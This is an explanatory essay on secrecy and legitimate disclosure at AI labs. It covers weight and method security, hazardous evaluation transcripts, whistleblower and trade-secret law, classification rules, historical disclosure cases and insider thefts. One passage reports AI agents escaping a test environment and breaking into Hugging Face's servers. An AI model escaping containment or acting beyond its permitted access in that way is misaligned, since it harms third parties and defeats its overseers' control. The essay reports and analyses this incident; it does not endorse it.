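# Information security and legitimate disclosure in organizations developing AI

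## What AI labs keep secret, and who may need to know it

In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had fired three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Information security means keeping information from people who should not have it. Every company does this to some extent, but an AI lab (an organization that trains advanced AI models) has unusual reasons to do more, because some of what its staff know could help a stranger hurt a great many people. The staff also know things that a regulator or an outside expert may need to hear, and US law gives employees certain rights to speak. Legitimate disclosure means giving information to someone with a proper claim to it, by a route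 the law allows. Arguments about disclosure tend to go wrong early because people treat "confidential information" as a single thing.

### Four kinds of secret

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called model weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, defines a weight much as engineers do, as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards without facing the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer. If the weights are posted online, the hosting site can delete them, which stops casual users,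 but anyone who saved the file still has it.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank the most important work in AI security. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. (Three of the authors disclose that they work for a security firm that could gain business from some of the paper's recommendations.) But the harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do that freely available ones can't, since Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have put the weights of some models online for anyone to download.

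Training methods and model designs are harder to secure than weights because people can remember them and pass them on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for discoveries that let a developer train powerful models with fewer resources or that unlock new abilities. A rival who learns a method can use it to build future models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated. Much of the damage is commercial, but a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train also lets more groups build one. The same paper says the field has probably neglected the security of methods more than that of weights.

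Hazardous capability information means details that would materially help someone cause serious harm, either with an AI system or by a method the system found. If a lab tests whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen, the final score would help a criminal very little, but the transcript of what the testers typed and the model answered could help a lot. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal facts about specific pathogens, or weak points in a model's safeguards. Someone could use the facts about pathogens to cause harm without stealing the model. Even a risk estimate alone can do some damage, because a malicious actor who learns that a model is good at a particular misuse has a new reason to steal it, as *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network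 of AISIs?* (2025) points out. It is sensible to exempt information that people can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model, as California's legislators did when they defined catastrophic risk.

The remaining secrets are ordinary business information and embarrassing facts, such as prices, a launch date, or a skipped safety test. If they get out, the lab loses money or reputation. Disclosure rarely harms outsiders, who occasionally have a serious need for the information.

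The clearest recent case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell the victim. Regardless of when OpenAI knew, the attacker's identity was embarrassing for it to disclose and urgently useful for Hugging Face to know. A full account of a break-in like that could also contain attack steps that a stranger could copy. Because the same document can contain both embarrassing and hazardous facts, labs and evaluators rely heavily on redaction, the removal of specified passages before others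 see a document.

### Five audiences

Colleagues are often the first to notice a mistake, and they have a legal right to discuss their working conditions with one another. But an engineer on an unrelated product seldom needs the weights of an unreleased model or a transcript about pathogens. Security staff usually apply a need-to-know rule, under which people see restricted information only if their work requires it.

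An internal safety body or a board of directors can see nearly everything and can stop a launch. Its weakness is that it belongs to the company. In June 2024, a group including current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier AI bill quotes their view that companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that custom-built governance structures won't fix this.

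Government officials can keep information confidential and can also compel a company to act. California's SB 53 gives state officials information about AI risks that it withholds from the public. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of this internal use. Legislators amended the bill so that developers no longer had to publish these assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. The law as passed requires developers to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and members of the public can't get the summaries through a records request.

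Where no statute applies, labs largely decide whether to tell the government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer chooses what information to include, and the reviewers found no commitment to publish its evaluation reports.

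Outside evaluators are independent organizations that get access to a lab's models, staff or records to assess risk. One is METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators need more detail than the public does, since they can't check a result without knowing how the lab produced it. *Expanding External Access* suggests three ways for a lab to reduce the risk of sharing that detail: cut sensitive passages that aren't central to the result, send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, or have evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. What evaluators disclose is a separate decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that they share their full findings privately with the developer, and lays out options for public disclosure, ranging from none to a detailed report.

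Telling the press or the public a secret also means telling hostile governments and would-be poisoners. But the press and the public can put pressure on a company from outside, and for that they mostly need conclusions rather than technical instructions.

A safety engineer in California might believe that a model about to ship gives real help with a biological weapon, and have a transcript to prove it. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause for her belief and reports it to her manager or the state's Attorney General. If she posts the transcript online, she spreads the help she was worried about. She could instead tell a journalist that managers overruled the safety team, without sharing the transcript. That would reveal nothing hazardous, but SB 53 would not protect her for it, because the law does not name journalists or outside evaluators as recipients.

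### What binds an employee

Most of these secrets are subject to a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal specified information. If she breaks it, the employer can sue her for damages or ask a judge to order her to stop. The wording determines what the agreement covers, and a broadly worded one can cover facts that would embarrass the employer as well as facts that would be dangerous to reveal.

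Trade secret law applies on top of the contract. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Weights and unpublished training methods easily meet this definition. Facts an employee memorized on the job may also qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states. Someone who learned a secret under a duty of confidence, such as one created by a non-disclosure agreement, and discloses it without consent commits misappropriation, and the owner can sue. Prosecutors can bring charges if the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew that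 the owner would be harmed. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 15 if the person meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, under the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and the section after it.

Trade secret law protects information based on its economic value, which is not a very good guide to how dangerous the information is. The law plainly covers a customer list, but it may not cover a pathogen protocol that a model produced during testing, because the protocol might be worth nothing to a competitor even if it is the most dangerous document the lab has.

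Some statutory rights override these restraints. The same chapter of the U.S. Code protects a person from trade secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts or refer there to a policy document that covers reporting. An employer who doesn't can still sue, but cannot collect punitive damages or attorney's fees from an employee who never got the notice. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files, and it covers only liability under trade secret law, so an employee sued for breach of contract needs some other protection.

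California's SB 53 protects a narrow group of AI developers' employees who report safety concerns. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making any contract or policy that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which concerns suspected violations of law, even though a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law.

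### Three interests that people confuse

US labor law protects most private-sector workers when they engage in concerted activity, which means acting together, or one employee acting on behalf of others, over pay or working conditions. For example, two engineers might go to a newspaper together because they think long overnight shifts leave people too tired to notice alarms during test runs. *Concerted Activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this law, lists joining with co-workers to talk to the media about workplace problems as one example. The NLRB's *Employee Rights* adds two employees discussing safety concerns with each other. Workers can lose this protection if they knowingly and maliciously lie, or if they publicly disparage the employer's product without connecting the complaint to a labor dispute. An engineer who says publicly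 only that the company's model is bad may therefore not be protected.

A protected report is a disclosure that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. One person can make it alone, and it need not concern working conditions. For example, SB 53 protects a risk assessor who tells the Attorney General that her employer has published a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, provided she has reasonable cause to believe it. Protection depends partly on who receives the report, which usually isn't the case when co-workers raise a grievance about working conditions together.

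Public accountability is the interest that people outside a lab have in learning what it is doing and holding it responsible for the results. It rests mostly on duties that legislators place on companies. In California, for example, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and must state how far third-party evaluators took part. If it doesn't, only the Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who leaks the unpublished summary to a reporter might well serve public accountability, but that doesn't give her a right to leak it.

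### The cost of a leak and the cost of silence

People who favor tight secrecy argue that disclosure, unlike a bad policy, cannot be reversed. Once people know how to produce a pathogen, a lab cannot make them forget. They also argue that an employee who decides alone to publish may misjudge which details are dangerous, because she has only some of the relevant information. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they exempted incident reports and employees' reports from public-records requests, on the ground that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

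But the lab itself usually decides what is too dangerous to share, and it has a financial interest in the decision. The Right to Warn letter complained of companies' "weak obligations" to tell the world what they know about AI's risks. The legislators partly agreed, finding that not all developers report enough to protect the public. Secrecy also lets honest mistakes go unnoticed. A lab that runs a safety test badly may believe the reassuring result. An outside evaluator could catch the error by reading the full transcripts, but probably not by reading a summary. However, the full transcripts might also contain the pathogen details.

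On the public evidence, silence looks like a bigger problem than theft so far, but that evidence is limited because some thefts may have gone unreported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, whereas the delay in the Hugging Face case is documented. However, a lab whose weights were stolen would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and SB 53 would not necessarily require it to report the theft. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

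## Deciding what information to restrict

A lab should settle how it marks documents before a dispute starts, because a manager embarrassed by a document can easily come to believe that it is dangerous. The US government has dealt with this problem for decades through classification, which formally marks information as secret and legally limits who may receive it. Its written rules are better than its record of following them, and a lab can learn from both.

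Most of the rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 (full text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page). The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, described it as the source of the current rules. ISOO had not announced a replacement in its notices up to November 4, 2026. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't bind a company doing its own research, but the company can borrow from it.

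### A marking procedure

Whoever marks a document should name the harm that disclosure would cause, check whether the detail adds to what is already public, and choose the narrowest restriction that prevents the harm. They should also record who made the decision and why, set an expiry date for the restriction, and let colleagues challenge the decision.

Naming the harm comes first because everything else depends on it. Under the order, officials may classify information only if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe that damage. A reason for restricting information should therefore state a harm, such as "an untrained reader could repeat this experiment," rather than just call the information "sensitive." Section 1.7 also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative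 error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A company can't copy the ban on restraining competition, since it is entitled to keep trade secrets from its rivals, but it can label commercial secrets separately so that nobody presents a price list as hazardous information.

Comparing a document with public information requires someone who knows the subject. A search engine can show that a fact is online, but not whether the document corrects a common error or puts scattered facts in the right sequence. Leaked information may also remain restricted, because under the order an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything.

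The order classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, respectively. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. Each document must show which portions are classified and which aren't. If the classified part is small, the author should move it to a separate addendum whenever feasible, so that the rest can be shared freely.

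Every classified document must also identify the person who made the decision and give a concise reason. Only designated officials can make an original classification decision, and they must have yearly training that covers how to avoid overclassification. An employee without this authority who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This last rule would suit a lab well, because a tester whose model produces something alarming could restrict access to the transcript at once and leave the decision to a trained reviewer, preferably one outside the team that the transcript might embarrass.

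The official chooses a specific date or event when the restriction will expire. If she can't determine one within 10 years, the default is 10 years, which she can extend to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. These limits don't apply to information that would reveal a human intelligence source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is much too long for most AI secrets, since a test score may be out of date within months. A lab would do better to tie expiry to events, such as the release of a model or the repair of a flaw.

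Under Section 1.8, people with authorized access who believe in good faith that a marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution, offer review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them that they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several departments. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records one such appeal that year, from someone at the National Security Agency. The Appeals Panel upheld the classification but ordered the agency to mark the individual portions more finely. One appeal is a small number for a government in which 1,661 people have original classification authority, although disputes that agencies settle themselves never reach the Appeals Panel.

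### Secret at birth, or open until marked

Under Executive Order 13526, information becomes secret only when an official marks it. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts a whole category of information automatically, without an official having to name a harm or make a decision, so this information is nicknamed "born secret." The Act defines "Restricted Data" as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government removes it. On the government's reading, a weapon design is restricted even if a physicist works it out at home from library books.

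The rule protects a dangerous document from the moment it is created. But it also restricts harmless material, and it can bind people who never agreed to keep a secret. A lab could use a limited version in which every transcript from a pathogen test starts out restricted and a reviewer must confirm or lift the restriction within 30 days. Without the deadline, transcripts that nobody got around to reviewing would stay restricted permanently.

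President Reagan made openness the default for university science. According to Physics Today, officials who feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology had used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies had protested, and a National Academy of Sciences study had found that although much technology was reaching the Soviet Union, universities and open publication accounted for little of it.

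The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189, made it policy to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the government should use classification, and the funding agency should consider whether it is needed before awarding the grant.

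The directive has gaps because it allows any other restrictions provided for by statute and lets agencies periodically review ongoing research for possible classification, which Physics Today called a loophole. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critic also complained of a loophole. The Defense Department nevertheless reaffirmed the policy in 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

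Directive 189 covers federally funded research and excludes proprietary work, so it doesn't apply to most of what an AI lab does. It is still useful to a lab because it discourages a vague category between open and restricted. If a company's publication reviewer holds up a safety paper for months and can't name a harm, the paper is restricted in practice without anyone having to justify the restriction.

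### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of a draft article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They said they did not want to stop the whole article and offered to help rewrite the technical parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued to prevent publication.

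*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, sets out both sides' arguments. The magazine argued that Morland's facts were already public, that any diligent reader could find them, and that citizens needed them to judge the government's nuclear secrecy. The government replied that the article had a core of information nobody had published before. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, swore that the design concepts in the draft did not appear in the public literature. The government also argued that public facts can become dangerous when someone selects the right ones and puts them together.

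Judge Warren sided with the government. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by allowing it to avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. He also found "no plausible reason" why the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy.

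Warren based his decision on the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He offered the parties mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and people from the media. When that failed, he issued the injunction, which to his knowledge was the first of its kind in American history.

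The injunction against the article held for about six months. In September 1979, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, containing much of the same information, and the government moved to dismiss its own case. The article ran that November. Independent experts argued that it held no "secret" to building a bomb, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. In the motion to dismiss, government lawyers said that some of the material they had filed with the court was more sensitive than the article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper report from the time.

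It's hard to say who was right about the danger, because a country that found the article useful would have had no reason to say so. Warren's point about synthesis seems sound, and it matters more now that an AI model can collect and order scattered facts in seconds. But the injunction failed because outsiders could do what Morland had done, and a reviewer who asks only insiders whether something is public may not notice how close outsiders are to working it out themselves.

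The Federation of American Scientists suggested in a brief to the court that recombinant DNA research might someday present a harder case, by revealing means of destruction that nobody should publish while raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread between humans. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a scientific conference that his team had made a strain that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had done similar work. The US National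 Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, and both men had submitted papers to leading journals.

The main result was already public when the government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee. The board could not order changes because it had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Its members deliberated for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that they voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full.

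The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended a narrow restriction. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would set up secure access to those details for people with a legitimate need.

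Fouchier wanted to publish everything, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives his reasons. He thought that countries where the virus was circulating needed to know which mutations to look for so they could stop an outbreak early, and that terrorists had much easier options than modifying bird flu. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication.

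The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts, and also received a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data could improve surveillance, and they feared that American redaction would damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters concluded that the manuscript would enable misuse in the near term. They doubted that health agencies could make much use of the mutations soon, because the virus might evolve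 differently in nature than in the laboratory.

Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction was also unworkable, because there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported that the government accepted the board's advice in April. Both papers were out by the end of June.

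The Dutch government had separately required Fouchier to obtain an export permit before publishing. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Two years later, an appeal court annulled that ruling without settling whether the requirement was lawful. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that, in the appeal court's view, the lower court should never have heard the case because Fouchier had applied for the permit and received it.

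The manuscripts and the evidence had both changed by the time the board reversed its decision, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was foolish. But the board had recommended withholding the methods before anyone had built a way to share them. A lab that plans to redact a report should first decide who will receive the missing passages and who will run the system for sharing them. The board also noted that researchers and funders should deal with these risks early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready. For a lab, that means deciding before a dangerous-capability test where the transcripts will go.

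### Overclassification and the case for caution

Nobody can count unnecessary secrets directly, so the official evidence is indirect. ISOO inspectors examined 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether a document deserved protection, so 34% is not the rate of unnecessary classification. The inspectors' review of nine classification guides, the manuals that tell staff how to mark information, is more worrying. Eight had some deficiency, and three either lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

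Appeals offer better evidence. In the same year, the appeals panel decided on 33 documents that agencies had refused to release. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies on 7. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* reproduces an older official count, which shows that the panel released more information from 64% of the 1,195 documents it had decided on since May 1996. These documents aren't a random sample, since people tend to appeal when they expect to win. Many are also old, and some, such as a group about American involvement in Laos in 1961, may well have deserved protection at the time. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that agencies keep secrets too long than that they classify too much in the first place.

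The delays are long. About 1,200 appeals were waiting at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 for other reasons, and received 34 new ones. At that pace, the backlog would take 50 years to clear. According to ISOO, more than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their own deadlines. ISOO introduced new procedures in August 2026 to reduce the delays. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) objects that interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission are still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes.

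A defender of secrecy could accept all these figures and still favor cautious marking, using a more general form of Warren's disparity of risk. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a document leads to a disaster, *H* the size of the disaster, and *C* the harm done by keeping the document secret. Restriction makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that a document has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths. The expected loss from releasing it is 10 deaths, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. Yet 99,999 out of 100,000 such documents would be harmless. Under these conditions, a sensible policy would produce a high rate of harmless secrets, so a high rate doesn't show that officials are careless.

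I think this argument is right about a small class of information and wrong as a general policy.

This argument doesn't apply to a document whose release couldn't cause a disaster, because *H* is then small. *C* can also include lives, as the board's majority believed when it weighed flu surveillance against misuse. In an AI lab, hiding a danger from colleagues could lead to a launch that nobody can undo. And the irreversibility of publication is a reason to wait only if someone eventually reviews the document, which the government's backlog suggests often doesn't happen.

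Executive Order 13526 makes a similar compromise. Information is normally left unclassified if there is doubt about the need to classify it, but key weapon design concepts are exempt from the usual time limits on classification. A lab could restrict transcripts that show dangerous capabilities first and review them afterwards, but require a reason before restricting anything else.

### An invented example: the five-part memo

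Suppose the head of testing at a lab writes a short memo about an unreleased model. The memo, the lab and the numbers are invented.

| Part of the memo | Harm to outsiders from disclosure | Hazard marking | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dangerous instructions that the model produced | Could help someone injure many people | Named reviewers only | No fixed date; review every year |
| (b) The model's test score, 61% | Slight: may attract thieves | Staff and outside evaluators | Release of the model |
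| (c) The score exceeds the company's limit of 50% | Slight, for the same reason | Same as the score | Release of the model |
| (d) A manager's decision to launch anyway | None | None | Not applicable |
| (e) Four of the safety team's nine posts are empty | None | None | Not applicable |

Only the instructions clearly need the tightest restriction, because a stranger could act on them directly. A specialist should still compare them with the public literature. The lab can relax the marking if the instructions only repeat a textbook, but should keep it if they assemble scattered facts into a working sequence, because Warren's reasoning then applies.

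The score is less clear-cut. A breakdown by task might show where the model helps most, so the lab should restrict the breakdown as tightly as the instructions and give only the overall percentage the lighter marking. The lab may also not have the final say. In June 2026 the White House issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. If the government classified a score from that process, the lab could not release it on its own authority.

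The fact that the model crossed the limit is less useful to a thief than the score is, but much more useful to employees and the board, because it means the company's own rule now applies. Disclosing it would mainly harm the company's reputation, and under section 1.7 that harm would not justify classification.

The manager who decided to launch has the strongest motive to mark the memo secret, but he can't name a way a stranger could use his decision to hurt anyone, so his case for secrecy is the weakest. He can still keep the launch date confidential until the launch, under the separate label for business secrets.

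Employees are generally free to discuss understaffing because it is a working condition. A lab can still restrict a rota that shows when nobody is watching the servers, because it would help an intruder.

The manager might also argue that the memo as a whole reveals more than its parts. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually harmless facts, but only if the combination reveals something new that itself meets the standard for classification. Under that test, he would have to say what new information the combination reveals. Together, parts (b) to (e) mainly reveal that the company broke its own rule while it was short of safety staff.

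The author can avoid most of this trouble by putting the instructions in a separate addendum and noting in the memo who holds it. An engineer could then take the other four parts to the board without carrying anything a stranger could use, and only a concern about the instructions themselves would need a reporting channel designed to handle secrets.

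## Limiting access without hiding dangers from staff

Once a lab has marked a document as hazardous, someone has to decide who may open it. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War. His memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) gives a simple version of need to know, which is that each person should know everything the job requires and nothing else. This rule obliges an employer to tell staff what their jobs require as well as to withhold the rest. People tend to remember only the withholding, and a lab that is tightening its security can easily forget its duty to inform.

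### Need to know, compartments and logs

What a person needs to know depends on their task rather than their rank, so their access should end when the task does. Labs have to check for access that is no longer needed, because people rarely complain about having too much.

A compartment is a project open only to people on an approved list. It limits what one dishonest employee or hacked account can take, but it can also hide a danger from the people who would recognize it. Suppose one team knows that a test environment has a gap in its network filter, and another knows that the next model is unusually good at finding such gaps. Even if both teams are careful, neither knows enough to foresee that the model could get through the filter.

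An access log records who opened which file and when. After a leak, a lab can start its investigation with the log instead of employees' personal phones. OpenAI asked three researchers to unlock theirs in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). A log is useful only if someone reads it, and it doesn't record what a person remembers or says aloud. It can also expose an honest employee, since a manager who sees who opened a safety report can guess who complained about it. Security staff outside the project should hold the logs, and the project's managers shouldn't be able to search them.

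### Protecting model weights

Most discussion of securing weights uses a scale of five security levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale and defines each level by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
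| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

A report by Nevo and colleagues identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report advises labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. However, the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, and expected this to become less common.

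Labs' public claims are hard to place on the scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, which makes a very large file slow to steal. But Anthropic had amended its safety policy that month so that the standard behind these controls didn't require stopping sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework matched particular dangerous capabilities to RAND levels, which shows what security the company thinks it should achieve but not what it has achieved. SL5 is still more a goal than a description of any lab's security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centers, describes defenses that "could plausibly thwart" the world's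 most capable attackers.

Restricting access to a model's weights rarely conflicts with safety work. Someone looking for a dangerous behavior needs to run the model and read the results, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. A lab can let hundreds of employees query a model through a controlled interface while allowing almost nobody to download it.

Access to training methods is harder to limit without hiding dangers, because a colleague who understands a method well enough to find a flaw in it also understands it well enough to take it to a competitor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the scale to the know-how behind models, listing 44 kinds of attack and five matching levels of protection. RAND calls the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a lab still has to decide how much protection its methods need and how many potential critics it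 is willing to exclude.

### Two insider cases

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is trade-secret theft meant to benefit a foreign government. The trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). The trade secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI. Meanwhile he was setting up his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

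In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

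The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department sanctioned his company and four others in October, but it didn't need a court's approval to do so.

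Ding's uploads went on for almost a year. A tighter access list could have kept him from pages he didn't need, but it can't stop employees from stealing material their job requires. A lab depends on somebody noticing unusual copying to stop that kind of theft.

The allegations in the second case have not been proven in court. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national whom the FBI arrested on October 9, 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI found a recording device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Cameras had allegedly recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times that month, though he had no authority to enter it. After finding the device, the company allegedly installed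 a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

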